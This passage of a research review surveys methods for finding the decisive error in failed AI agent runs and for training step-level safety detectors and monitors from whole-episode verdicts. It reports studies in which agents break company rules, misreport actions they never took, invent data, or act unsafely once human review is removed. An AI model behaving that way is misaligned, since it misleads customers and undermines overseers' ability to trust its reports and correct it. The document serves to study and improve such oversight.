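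Finding the deciding error was difficult partly because the records contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the runs. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, with complete records of 220 failed runs. A model that could search the records identified the deciding step correctly 17% of the time when it had only the agents' outputs and 30% of the time when it had the complete records.

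Stronger models also help. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, tested two models on the same short runs from Who&When. Binary search found the labelled step 22.2% of the time with GPT-4o and 41.8% with GPT-5.

### SOAP: learning from failed runs

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' own method, SOAP, learns from runs known to have failed, without labels on their steps, so it directly tests how much outcome labels can reveal about individual steps.

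SOAP uses a language model as a reader, without further training. The reader doesn't have to be the model that ran the agents. SOAP averages the reader's internal activations over the words in each step, which gives one vector, or long list of numbers, per step. It then applies singular value decomposition to the vectors from all the reference runs. This finds a set of perpendicular directions and orders them by how much of the vectors' combined size lies along each. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so these directions mainly describe ordinary behavior.

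A step v then gets a spectral score:

S(v) = 1 / [average of (v · u)² over the chosen directions u]

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Decisive errors tend to have a smaller component along the chosen directions, so they get higher scores. The first directions may reflect only writing style and format, and the last ones mostly noise, so SOAP uses a band of neighboring directions among the first 20.

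This score has a weakness that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call downstream contamination. After a mistake, the agent works from false information, and the error messages and failed retries that follow can look worse than the mistake. A method that scores each step separately will then select a step that came after the mistake.

SOAP corrects for this by passing blame backwards. It uses the reader's attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. Let w(i, t) be the share of step t's attention to earlier steps that goes to step i. The blame that step i receives from later steps is a weighted average of their scores:

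B(i) = Σ w(i, t) × S(t) / Σ w(i, t), summed over all later steps t

final score of step i = S(i) + γ × B(i)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. Because B is an average, an early step doesn't gain blame just by having many steps after it.

In an invented example, γ is 0.6 and each step passes blame only to the earlier step it draws on most:

| Step | What happens | Spectral score | Steps that pass blame to it | B | Final score |
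|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the log | 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | It restores a stale backup without checking | 0.5 | 3 and 4 | 0.7 | 0.92 |
| 3 | An error message reports missing orders | 0.6 | none | 0 | 0.60 |
| 4 | The agent repeats the failed command | 0.8 | none | 0 | 0.80 |

In a real run from Who&When, an agent wrote code at step 2 that assumed a web search would return results. The search returned nothing, and the code crashed at step 4. The spectral score was highest for the crash, but the correction in the final score moved the choice to the faulty code.

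### How well SOAP works, and why

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues compared SOAP with the three prompting methods and several newer ones. ErrorProbe prompts a model to investigate the record in several roles and verify its conclusion. OAT learns what successful runs look like and flags departures from them. StepFinder learns from step labels on runs that its developers had deliberately corrupted. None of the methods received the right answer to the task. The table shows how often each found the labelled step:

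| Method | Model | Who&When, short runs | Who&When, long runs | TraceElephant, Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | Qwen3.5-9B | 17.5% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| Step-by-step | Qwen3.5-9B | 10.6% | 16.1% | 10.9% |
| StepFinder | Qwen3.5-9B | 15.9% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| OAT | Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 10.1% | 18.8% |
| ErrorProbe | Qwen3.5-9B | 39.7% | 21.8% | 20.3% |
| ErrorProbe | GPT-4o | 38.6% | 21.8% | 28.3% |
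| ErrorProbe | GPT-5 | 49.2% | 16.1% | 20.3% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% | 23.2% |

SOAP did best among the methods that used the same small model, and its lead was largest on the long Who&When runs. It took less than a second per run, compared with about six for ErrorProbe. However, ErrorProbe did slightly better than SOAP on the short runs when it used GPT-5, and better on the TraceElephant runs when it used GPT-4o. The test sets are small, with only 29 long Who&When runs in each, and SOAP's scores on these three sets varied by about three to four percentage points between random splits of the data.

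SOAP also needs some step labels. It uses labels on 20% of the runs to choose its settings, including the band of directions, the value of γ and the number of earlier steps that share the blame. These choices matter a great deal. On the short runs, using the first directions instead of the chosen band reduced the accuracy of the spectral score from 39.2% to 12.7%. A simple classifier trained on the same labels found the right step in 43.9% of the short runs and 20.7% of the long ones. SOAP therefore makes better use of a few labels than ordinary training does, particularly on long runs.

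SOAP benefits from examples of how agents usually behave, but the labels marking those examples as failures seem to add little. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones and chose the settings again, SOAP still found 33.3% of the errors in the short runs and 25.3% in the long ones. When they built the reference from new runs that included both successes and failures, accuracy on the short runs was 46.6%, almost the same as with failures only. In another test, failed runs from a different benchmark were a better reference than successful ones for the short runs (42.9% against 38.1%) but no better for the long ones.

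The attention step raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the short runs, but by only about one percentage point on the long Who&When runs. Attention shows which text the reader drew on, which is only indirect evidence that one step caused an error in another.

### Rebuilding the links between steps

Other methods deal with downstream contamination by having a language model work out how the steps depend on one another. FALAT, the method of Rafi and colleagues, first describes how the task should be done, using the instructions, the agents' roles, the tools and the failed final answer. It leaves out the intermediate steps because a run can be consistent with its own early mistake. It then marks suspicious steps and labels the links between them, for example whether a later step builds on an earlier one, corrects it, ignores it or introduces a new error. FALAT drops candidates whose effects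 never reached the final answer and keeps up to three. A model then judges whether correcting each one would have led to the expected result.

FALAT found the labelled step in 46.0% of the short Who&When runs and 29.1% of the long ones. An earlier method that also builds a graph of causes scored 37.3% and 17.0% with the same underlying models.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds two graphs. One records how information passed between steps, such as from a tool's result to a calculation that used it. The other traces how suspicious events spread, grew or were corrected. In one run, a browsing agent retrieved a ranking of films at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared it with a second ranking but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was in the retrieved table. Step 19 then gave the wrong number of shared films. DeFA therefore chose step 16 as the deciding error, as the annotators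 had.

Across all 184 Who&When runs, DeFA found the labelled step 48.9% to 52.7% of the time with three different models, 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points better than the best alternative with each model. On 300 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, it reached 80.3% with its best model, but even all-at-once prompting reached 69.7% with that model, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark. Who&When Pro inserts errors deliberately, so the location of each one is known. This probably makes the labels clearer, but the errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

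These scores can't show whether DeFA, FALAT or SOAP is best, because SOAP's tests used half of each group of runs and a much smaller model, while DeFA's pooled the short and long runs. A different experiment by Deng and colleagues gives better evidence that attribution is useful. They used DeFA's diagnoses to revise the written advice that an agent consults, and the agent's accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the advice system's usual diagnoses.

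### What a model knows but doesn't report

A model may also detect more than its answer shows. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used labelled steps to train probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes then scored the steps of new runs. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe found the labelled step in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompting method. On the long runs, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%.

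They conclude that the model has the information but doesn't output it. But the comparison favors the probes, which were trained on step labels, unlike the prompted model. A probe could, for example, learn where in a run annotators tend to place the error without detecting the error itself.

More direct evidence comes from a technique called grafting, which connects the parts of the model that attend most to the faulty step to the parts that determine its answer. Grafting raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 14.3% to 30.2% on the short runs, but only from 7.1% to 10.7% on the long ones. It needs no labels for the run under investigation, but it needs other labelled runs to find the right parts of the model.

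The gap may matter less for stronger models. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Terra, when asked directly, found the labelled step in 52.4% of the short runs and 35.7% of the long ones, better than any probe on the small models.

### Re-running the agent from an earlier step

All these methods produce a hypothesis. The definition of a decisive error suggests testing it by correcting the step and seeing what happens. Ma and colleagues do this with DoVer, a system that divides a failed run wherever the agents made a new plan. A language model suggests an error in each part. DoVer then changes the plan or an instruction at that point and runs the agents from there three times.

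DoVer counts the hypothesis as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carried out the change in at least two runs but made little or no progress. On tasks from Who&When, it confirmed about 16% of the hypotheses and refuted 14% to 21%. Most of the rest were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't follow the new instruction. On a set of easier tasks, it confirmed 35% and refuted 24%.

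A refuted hypothesis can be informative. In one run, the hypothesis was that a browsing agent had failed to find a data file, so DoVer told it to open the file. The agent did so, but the run still failed. It had already opened the file in the original run.

Confirmation requires more care, because a new run can succeed by luck. If the database agent skips the check on a stale backup, 30% of new runs from that point will succeed anyway. In three new runs, at least two will succeed 22% of the time, so a useless change would appear to be confirmed that often. If the agent makes the check, at least two of the three will succeed 97% of the time. The company should also re-run the agent from the same point without the change. Even then, a success shows only that the change helped, not that the original step was an error, because a more detailed instruction can rescue a run whose original instruction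 was reasonable.

Ma and colleagues also found that several changes could each repair the same run. A developer can learn which repairs work by re-running the agent, but may not find one decisive error. When Chen and colleagues added re-runs to their best method for reading records, its accuracy in finding the labelled step rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

In practice, it is hard to return the agent to exactly the same state. Ordinary records aren't enough, so Ma and colleagues had to produce new failed runs and save the state at every step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that current testing tools offer little support for replaying an agent's random choices. Developers may therefore be unable to tell a real defect from an unlucky run.

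Re-runs, like the continuations used for automatic step labels, may be impossible once the agent has done something irreversible. A company could copy its databases before every step, which would be expensive, or re-run the agent in a simulation, which might differ from the real system in a way that mattered. Re-running a live system could also repeat the harm, for example by exposing customer records a second time. FALAT and DeFA avoid these problems by having a model predict how the corrected run would go, but they don't test whether the correction would have worked.

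### Successful runs and faulty starts

Who&When and TraceElephant contain only failed runs, each with a labelled error. Accuracy on them therefore doesn't show how often a method would flag an error in a run where nothing went wrong. This false-alarm rate also matters for detectors that work during a run, before anyone knows the outcome.

By definition, a successful run contains no decisive error, so failure attribution never examines the migrations that succeeded even though the agent skipped the check. It can also miss violations in failed runs. Suppose the agent exposes customer records at step 10, then ruins the migration with a wrong command at step 50. Correcting step 10 would not have saved the migration, so the decisive error is at step 50. If a developer fixes only that step, the agent will complete the migration but still expose the records.

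Searching for the step where the agent erred also works badly when the fault was present from the start. If a stale backup can't be repaired, no correction can save the migration, so Zhang and colleagues' test finds no decisive error. Chen and colleagues' formula attributes the failure to step 1, whatever the agent did there, because failure is already inevitable at that step.

Ma and colleagues found a real case of this kind. Several of their hypotheses were inconclusive because the browsing agent had no tool for jumping to the end of a page and couldn't read PDF files. Better instructions didn't help until the researchers added the tool and fixed the PDF handling, after which DoVer could repair three of the runs. To test for a faulty start, a developer has to change the starting condition and rerun the whole episode. For the database agent that checks half the time, replacing a stale backup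 with a current one before the first step would cut the failure rate from 40% to 5% without correcting any of the agent's decisions.

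## Can one verdict on a whole episode train a detector for single steps?

Failure attribution examines a run after it has failed. For safety, a company would rather have a detector that checks each step while the agent is working, whether or not the run will succeed. Training one normally requires many steps that someone has labeled safe or unsafe. Several research groups have tried to train detectors with only one verdict per episode, so the training method has to infer which steps the verdict applies to. The verdict has to be about safety rather than success, because an agent can break a rule and still succeed.

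### From a verdict on a group to its members

Multiple-instance learning is machine learning from labels on groups of instances. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) gives the standard definition. A "bag" contains several instances, each with its own label that the learner never sees. The bag is positive if at least one instance is positive, and negative otherwise.

Suppose the bag is an episode, the instances are its steps, and "positive" means unsafe. A safe verdict means every step was safe, but an unsafe verdict means only that at least one step was unsafe. Ten steps have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of safe and unsafe, and an unsafe verdict rules out only the one in which all ten are safe.

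Comparing episodes quickly narrows down which step is unsafe if the agent's behavior varies. Suppose an agent has ten possible commands, only one of which is unsafe, and uses each command in half of its episodes, independently of the others. Every safe episode shows that all the commands in it are harmless. After seven safe episodes, the chance that a particular harmless command has appeared in none of them is 1 in 128, so there is a 93% chance that all nine harmless commands have been identified. Half of all episodes are safe, so this takes about 14 episodes. One unsafe episode then shows that the remaining command is the unsafe one.

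No amount of data can show which of two steps is unsafe if they always occur together. Suppose an agent always lists the customer table just before it copies the table to a public folder, and never does one without the other. The verdicts would be the same whether the listing, the copying or both were unsafe. A detector that flags the listing would look perfect in tests on this agent, but it would raise false alarms about an agent that lists tables for good reasons and miss one that copies them without listing them first. One safe episode with a listing and no copying would be enough to rule out the listing. An unsafe episode with copying and no listing would prove that copying is unsafe, but listing could still be unsafe too.

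Strict elimination is also fragile, since one mistaken "safe" verdict permanently clears an unsafe command. Practical methods therefore fit probabilities. If an unsafe command occurs in 10% of episodes and 5% of verdicts are wrong, about a third of the "unsafe" verdicts are mistaken. The command still stands out, because 95% of the episodes with it get an "unsafe" verdict, compared with 5% of those without it.

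Whole-episode verdicts save little labeling work if someone has to read the transcript to judge whether anything unsafe happened, because that reader will usually find the unsafe step and could mark it with almost no extra effort. They save work when they arrive without such a reading. Burnwal and colleagues give the examples of vehicle accidents and toxic content that chatbot users report. But such reports cover only the harm that somebody noticed.

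### Steps that are unsafe only in context

No method that judges steps one at a time can detect the database agent's skipped check. Every migration touches the data, including the safe ones, so the safe verdicts show that this command is not a violation by itself. The check appears only in safe episodes, so it is not a violation either. No single command is unsafe, yet half of the episodes are. The violation is touching the data without checking first, so a detector needs some memory of earlier steps.

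Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, built such a memory into their models. They noticed that learning step rewards from labels on whole runs is a multiple-instance problem, with runs as bags and steps as instances. Their labels were total scores, not safety verdicts, and they minimized

Σ (R − Σ r̂(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁))²,

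where R is a run's total score, r̂ is the estimated reward for a step, and h is a hidden state that the network updates at each step. Without h, this is the least-squares form of return decomposition.

In one of their five simulated tasks, a treasure is worth points only if the agent has already collected a key, and the visible state doesn't show whether it has. This has the same structure as the backup check. The average squared errors were:

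| Model | Error in the total score | Error in the step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Memory, trained to predict only the total | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Memory, trained to predict rewards that add up to the total (best version) | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The model in the middle row predicted totals best. Early and colleagues had to derive its step rewards afterwards from changes in the predicted total, and on average these were hardly better than those of the model without memory. A detector's accuracy on whole-run verdicts is therefore weak evidence that it identifies the right steps.

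The researchers also swapped labels between runs to imitate unreliable judges. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before their best model did as badly as the memoryless one did with correct labels. But all the labels came from a program, and human judges' mistakes may be less random than these swaps.

### Comparing groups of runs

Burnwal and colleagues' SafeMIL needs even less labelling. It starts with 50 runs known to violate a safety limit and 200 unlabelled runs, a mix of safe and unsafe. Each bag is a group of runs instead of the steps of one run. One bag contains K known unsafe runs, and the other contains K unlabelled runs. If a share α of the unlabelled runs is safe, the second bag contains at least one safe run with probability 1 − (1 − α)^K. With α = 0.2, that is 83% for bags of 8 and almost 100% for bags of 64.

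A network estimates a cost between 0 and 1 for every step, and a bag's score S is the average total cost of its runs, with later steps discounted. Training minimizes

loss = −log [exp(S_bad) / (exp(S_bad) + exp(S_unlabelled))],

which is small when the bad bag has the higher score. The agent then learns by imitating the unlabelled runs, with more weight on those that have a low estimated cost.

On three simulated robots with a speed limit, this produced safer agents than the four other imitation methods in the comparison. On three navigation tasks, it did better on one and was competitive on the other two. On one of the speed-limit tasks, safety improved as the bags grew, then levelled off.

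Burnwal and colleagues also prove that the bad bag has the higher score whenever the other bag contains a safe run, but they assume that all bad runs have about the same cost. If the costs vary, a single safe run among 64 may not noticeably change the average.

In another test, Burnwal and colleagues replaced the runs in each bag with short fragments, in one case 128 single steps, and the agent was about as safe as before. With single steps, the method can learn only which steps are more common in bad runs than in the mixture. This works for speeding, which a bad run may contain many times. But if each bad run has 60 steps and exposes customer data once, a bag of 128 steps contains about two exposures. Any harmless habit that is common in bad runs would get part of the blame.

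### Step credits that multiply

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) builds the asymmetry between safe and unsafe verdicts into the detector. The network estimates the probability that each step is safe, given what came before, and multiplies these probabilities. A run gets a high score only if every factor is close to 1, so a single factor near 0 marks the whole run as unsafe.

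Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, develop the idea for violations that later steps can't undo. Let Pₜ be the estimated probability that the agent has not yet violated the rule by step t. The credit of a step is

credit of step t = Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁,

with P set to 1 before the first step. When the credits are multiplied, every intermediate P cancels, which leaves P for the whole run. The network can produce only credits between 0 and 1, so P can fall but never rise. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is −log P for a safe run and −log(1 − P) for an unsafe one.

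Suppose an unsafe run has ten steps, and a safe run consists of nine of the same steps. Two sets of credits fit the unsafe run equally well:

| Credits | P for the unsafe run | Loss | P for the safe run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 for the extra step, 0.99 for the others | 0.046 | 0.05 | 0.914 | 0.09 |
| 0.7345 for every step | 0.046 | 0.05 | 0.062 | 2.78 |

Only the safe run gives the network a reason to prefer the first set, which singles out the extra step.

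### A stricter limit than intended

Low and colleagues use the credits to train safer agents. They want the average P to be at least d, usually 0.9, so that about 90% of runs are acceptable. Standard training methods need costs that add up over the steps, so Low and colleagues define a step's cost as −log(credit) and require the average total cost to be at most −log d, which is 0.105 for d = 0.9.

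By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is never higher than the logarithm of the average, so an agent that meets the new limit also meets the original one, at least according to the network's estimates. The difference between the two sides is the approximation gap, and it can make the new limit much stricter than intended. Suppose P is 0.999 for 95% of runs and 0.01 for the other 5%. The average P is 0.95, which meets the original limit of 0.9, but the average of −log P is 0.23, more than twice what the new limit allows. To meet the new limit, the agent would have to reduce its bad runs to about 2.3%.

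Low and colleagues prove that the gap is at most the variance of P divided by 2ε², where ε is the lowest value P can take. They cap the cost of a step at 7, so ε is e^(−7T) for a run of T steps. Even with T = 1, the bound is about 600,000 times the variance. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose and describe it as a worst-case check. The gap is in the cautious direction, but errors in the network's estimates may not be.

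### Results with sparse and noisy verdicts

TraCeS was tested on 12 simulated robot tasks in which a hidden program counted unsafe moments, such as moving too fast or crossing a boundary. A run became unacceptable when the count passed 25. The trained agents averaged fewer than 25 unsafe moments on all 12 tasks, while the average for a simpler method that estimated the costs and the limit separately exceeded 25 on seven. An average below the limit can still include many runs above it, and on two tasks the trained agents' average was over 24.

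Most of these experiments also used far more than one verdict per run. The network received a verdict every 5 or 20 steps on whether the agent had violated the rule, for a total of 20 to 50 verdicts per run. Low and colleagues tried a single verdict at the end of each run on four tasks, with 5,000 labelled runs. The average count was 16.6 and 6.2 on two tasks, but 26.6 and 50.8 on the other two. With frequent verdicts on only 1,000 runs, all four averages stayed under 25.

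The choice of runs to label mattered too. With 1,000 labelled runs, choosing those where the network's cost estimates were least certain kept the average under the limit on every task, while choosing at random led to averages of about 31 on two tasks.

To test noisy labels, Low and colleagues reversed a share of the verdicts at random, again with 1,000 labelled runs. The table shows the average number of unsafe moments:

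| Task | No errors | 5% reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

The paper describes the method as robust to moderate noise, which fits the results on three of the tasks but not on Hopper, where the agent broke the limit when just 5% of the verdicts were wrong. The agents also tended to become more cautious. On AntRun, the reward for doing the task fell from 494 to 310 when 20% of the verdicts were wrong.

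In a small test, a person marked whether a simulated robot fell over within 150 steps. After training on 100 labelled runs, the robot stayed up in 67% of runs, compared with 50% and 33% for two other methods.

The estimated cost of single steps usually peaked near the point where the count of unsafe moments passed 25. The verdict changes there, but the unsafe moment that takes the count over the limit is no worse than the 25 before it. When a rule limits a total, no single step is the unsafe one, so the basic assumption of multiple-instance learning no longer holds. Low and colleagues caution that their credits are useful training signals but don't necessarily recover the true costs.

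### Which steps of a failed run to mark

A simpler approach is to copy the verdict onto the steps, so that every step of a failed run counts as failing. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with three alternatives. It studies robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A small network reads the model's internal activations and estimates at each step whether the robot is failing.

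The alternatives require a label for the onset of each failure, the moment when the mistake becomes apparent or a human operator would take over. A Gemini model labeled the onsets from videos for about one cent per failed run. Every step of a successful run counted as fine. The table shows the share of failures that the network caught at or before the onset, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A network that raised alarms equally often in failed and successful runs would score 20.

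| Steps of a failed run marked as failing | New tasks | New combinations of familiar elements | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps up to the onset (later steps left out) | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| Last 2.4 seconds before the onset (later steps left out) | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| Every step of the run | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| Last 2.4 seconds before the onset and all later steps | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |

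On these unfamiliar tasks, marking only the steps near the onset worked better than marking the whole run. On familiar tasks, marking the whole run worked better, mostly by a small margin. The clearest gain came from marking everything up to the onset and leaving out the rest. Podolinsky and colleagues think that the later steps teach the network what a failed scene looks like, which doesn't help it predict a failure. Marking the early steps as fine probably does harm too, because it trains the network to ignore early signs of trouble. The differences were less consistent on a second, smaller set of tasks.

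The experiment may exaggerate the harm of marking every step. An earlier detector called SAFE scored 40.4, 41.2 and 30.1 on the same three tests, much better than the new network when both were trained with labels on every step of failed runs. So other design choices matter too.

The study counts an alarm as a success even if it comes at the moment of failure, which leaves no time to react. It does not measure how many seconds of warning the detector gives. With the alarm threshold set for a 20% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 73% of failures by their onset on familiar tasks and raised false alarms in 19% of successful runs. On unfamiliar tasks, it caught 62%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 37%.

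In another check, moving the failure onset two seconds later raised the new detector's scores on unfamiliar tasks by 2.1 to 2.4 points and SAFE's by 3.5 to 4.0. This gives some indirect evidence that more of SAFE's alarms than the new detector's had come just after the failure.

### Verdicts on language-model agents

Developers train guard models to check the behavior of language-model agents for safety problems. BraveGuard (2026) learns from verdicts on whole runs, while StepGuard and DreamGuard (2026) learn from labels on single steps. A guard trained only on complete runs may rely on evidence from their later steps, such as an error message or an apology. That evidence is missing when the guard has to judge a run in progress.

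A verdict on the whole run can also train the agent itself. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion: Training Capable and Safe Computer-Use Agents*, take ordinary computer tasks and add a hazard, such as a phishing page, a deceptive pop-up or a malicious instruction in a file. A program checks after every step whether the agent has triggered the hazard. If it has, the whole run counts as unsafe, even if the agent later restores everything. They define the reward for a run as

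reward = task completion × safety,

where safety is 1 if no step triggered the hazard and 0 otherwise. Such a program could catch an agent that briefly exposes customer records, provided that someone had defined this as a hazard.

Here, a program checks single steps to produce the verdict on the run. It identifies which step triggered the hazard, but the verdict leaves that information out. The combined reward leaves out even more, because it is zero both for an agent that finishes the task unsafely and for one that stays safe but gets nothing done. A developer with such a program could train a step detector directly on the results for each step, although the detector might recognize only the kinds of hazard that the program covers.

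Kang and colleagues first trained a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate ordinary runs, refusals of harmful requests, and runs that avoided a hazard and still finished the task. After this stage, the model completed 49.7% of the tasks on OSWorld and avoided harm in 66.3% of the tests on OS-BLIND, where harmless-looking instructions lead to harm in a risky context. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks only, rewarding only completion. This raised task completion to 54.2% and lowered harm avoidance to 64.3%, so rewarding outcomes alone did little damage to what the model had already learned about safety.

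Most of the improvement in avoiding harm came from the refusals. The model may therefore have learned mainly to turn down suspicious tasks, so the result is only weak evidence that it can recognize a dangerous step within a legitimate task.

### A warning before the action or after it

To prevent harm, a detector has to judge an action before the agent carries it out. A TraCeS credit depends only on the current state, the action and the earlier steps, so a developer could in principle calculate it before the action runs. But training on a single verdict at the end doesn't ensure that the network learns to flag the harmful action rather than its aftermath. Suppose that whenever the agent copies customer records to a public folder at step 10, it deletes them at step 12. If both commands appear only in unsafe episodes, a detector that flags only the deletion fits every verdict, but its warning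 comes two steps too late.

Verdicts on unfinished episodes solve this problem. If a judge finds that the first 11 steps already contain a violation, the deletion can't be the first violation. Since later steps can't undo a violation, the judge can find the first one by binary search. This takes at most six verdicts in an unsafe episode of 60 steps, but it wouldn't find any later violations.

How early a detector can warn also depends on how its score works. In TraCeS, P can never recover after it falls. Suppose an agent sometimes lists the customer table and then leaks it, and sometimes lists it for a harmless reason. Giving the listing a low credit would increase the loss on every harmless episode that includes it, so training assigns the low credit to the leak instead. The detector then identifies the harmful action precisely but gives no advance warning. Podolinsky and colleagues train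 their network to treat every step before a failure as a warning sign, so its score can rise well before anything goes wrong, but it also raises more false alarms.

The precise check is enough to stop a command from publishing customer data if the check runs before the command does, but stopping a robot arm that is already swinging towards a glass requires the earlier warning.

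## How much unsafe behaviour do successful outcomes hide?

The database agent skips the required backup check in half of its episodes, and most of those episodes succeed anyway. It skips the check on a current backup in 40% of all episodes, and 95% of those succeed. It skips the check on a stale backup in another 10%, and 30% of those succeed. The agent therefore breaks the rule and succeeds in 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.41 of all episodes. Since it succeeds in 88% of all episodes, 47% of its successes contain a violation.

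That is close to the 50% of all episodes that contain a violation, so a success label filters out little. Investigating the failures doesn't help much either. Three-quarters of the failed migrations involve a skipped check, but failures are so rare that a company investigating all of them would find only 18% of the skipped checks.

| Agent's policy | Success rate | Successes with a violation | Episodes that succeed without a violation |
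|---|---|---|---|
| Always checks | 94% | 0% | 94% |
| Checks half the time | 88% | 47% | 47% |
| Never checks | 82% | 100% | 0% |

The success rates differ by only 12 percentage points, although one agent never breaks the rule and another always does. These shares follow from the probabilities assumed in the example. Finding the shares for a real agent requires examining its successful episodes.

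### Corrupt successes in customer service

Cao and colleagues did this for τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a customer, follows a company's written rules and changes records in a database. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on airline and retail tasks, with four attempts at each task and GPT-4.1 playing the customers. An episode counted as a clean success only if it passed the benchmark's own test and six further checks:

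- The agent's actions followed the company's rules.
- Its statements about those rules were accurate.
- The actions it reported matched the actions it took.
- The data it quoted matched what its tools had returned.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's direct questions or explained why it couldn't.

Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check:

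| Task and model | Success rate | Clean success rate | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Retail, Kimi | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Retail, Mistral | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline, Kimi | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline, Mistral | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The checks also changed the ranking. On retail tasks, Mistral had a higher success rate than Kimi but a lower clean success rate. GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts at 58% of the retail tasks but did so without any violation on only 24%, which was still the highest share for any model.

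Only some of these violations are unsafe actions. Among GPT-5's errors on airline tasks, 35% were actions that broke the rules, 30% were false statements about the rules, and 19% were mismatches between its words and its actions, such as promising a change and never making it. Nearly half of Kimi's errors were false statements about the rules, and Mistral often invented flight details or miscalculated refunds. Misinforming customers can harm them, but counting only forbidden actions would give a smaller corrupt share. The six checks treat a trivial misstatement and a serious breach as equally disqualifying.

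The figures also depend on the judgement of GPT-5, which read each transcript along with the rules and the expected solution, and marked the violations. Cao and colleagues then reviewed all 131 airline successes that it had marked as corrupt and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, as well as about 89% of a random sample of 150 of its other error reports. False alarms therefore explain little of the result. However, these reviews covered only violations that GPT-5 had reported, so they don't show how many it missed. GPT-5 was also one of the three agents. If it overlooked its own mistakes more often than those of the other models, its 27% would be too low.

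Some of the faults were in the benchmark, so an outcome label can be wrong even about whether the agent succeeded. A few task definitions left out legitimate ways to help the customer. In some tasks, one test accepted an alternative solution while another penalized any change to the database. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, which left the agent no chance to carry out the action. Some of these episodes still counted as successes.

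### Starting conditions that leave no safe option

Cao and colleagues counted violations in the benchmark's existing situations. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) instead changed the situation and kept the user's goal. It took 157 recorded episodes in which an agent's ordinary work created a risk, cut each one off at a critical point, and asked 20 models to write the next thought and action. Added variations brought the total to 1,249 test cases.

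Many cases come in pairs that differ in whether the agent has a safe path, meaning at least one action that fulfils the request as stated and avoids the risk. If there is no safe path, the agent should ask, warn, refuse or suggest something else. For the database agent, a request to migrate tonight has a safe path if there is time to check the backup, but not if the customer insists that the migration start before anyone can check.

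| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe path exists | Unsafe actions when none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| General open-weight models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

The rate rose for all 20 models, and also when the researchers compared only the 408 matched pairs. This is direct evidence about starting conditions because the researchers set them and judged the actions that followed. With records from ordinary use, they could not have separated the effect of a missing safe path from the effects of other differences between tasks.

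An outcome label based on the user's request would be especially misleading when no safe path exists, because the agent can earn a success label only by acting unsafely. An agent that stops or proposes an alternative gets the same label as one that tried and failed. Frontier models' most common response was to propose an alternative, which they did in 27% to 31% of these cases, while open-weight models more often carried out the request.

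Shang and colleagues also changed single features of the situation, such as how many people an action affects or whether anyone can review it before it takes effect. When they removed that review, 45 of the 86 cases (52%) in which a model had originally acted safely became unsafe. In one example, models that had held back from sharing customers' personal data shared the same data once the user had approved this in advance and become unavailable. Some of the 45 changes may be due to chance, because a model that acted safely once might not do so again in the same situation. But only 14 of 78 safe cases (18%) became unsafe when the action affected more people, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the 45.

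Three language models judged the actions by majority vote. In a validation test, a panel of five models agreed with people about safety in 79% of 84 cases, and in 97% of those where all five models agreed. The sample was chosen to include cases that divided the panel, so agreement may be higher on ordinary cases. Even so, judging errors could account for much of a rate as low as 5%, and the large gap between the two conditions is more reliable than either figure. The test also covers only the next action, so it doesn't show whether an agent would have corrected itself later.

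### Attacks on real systems during tests

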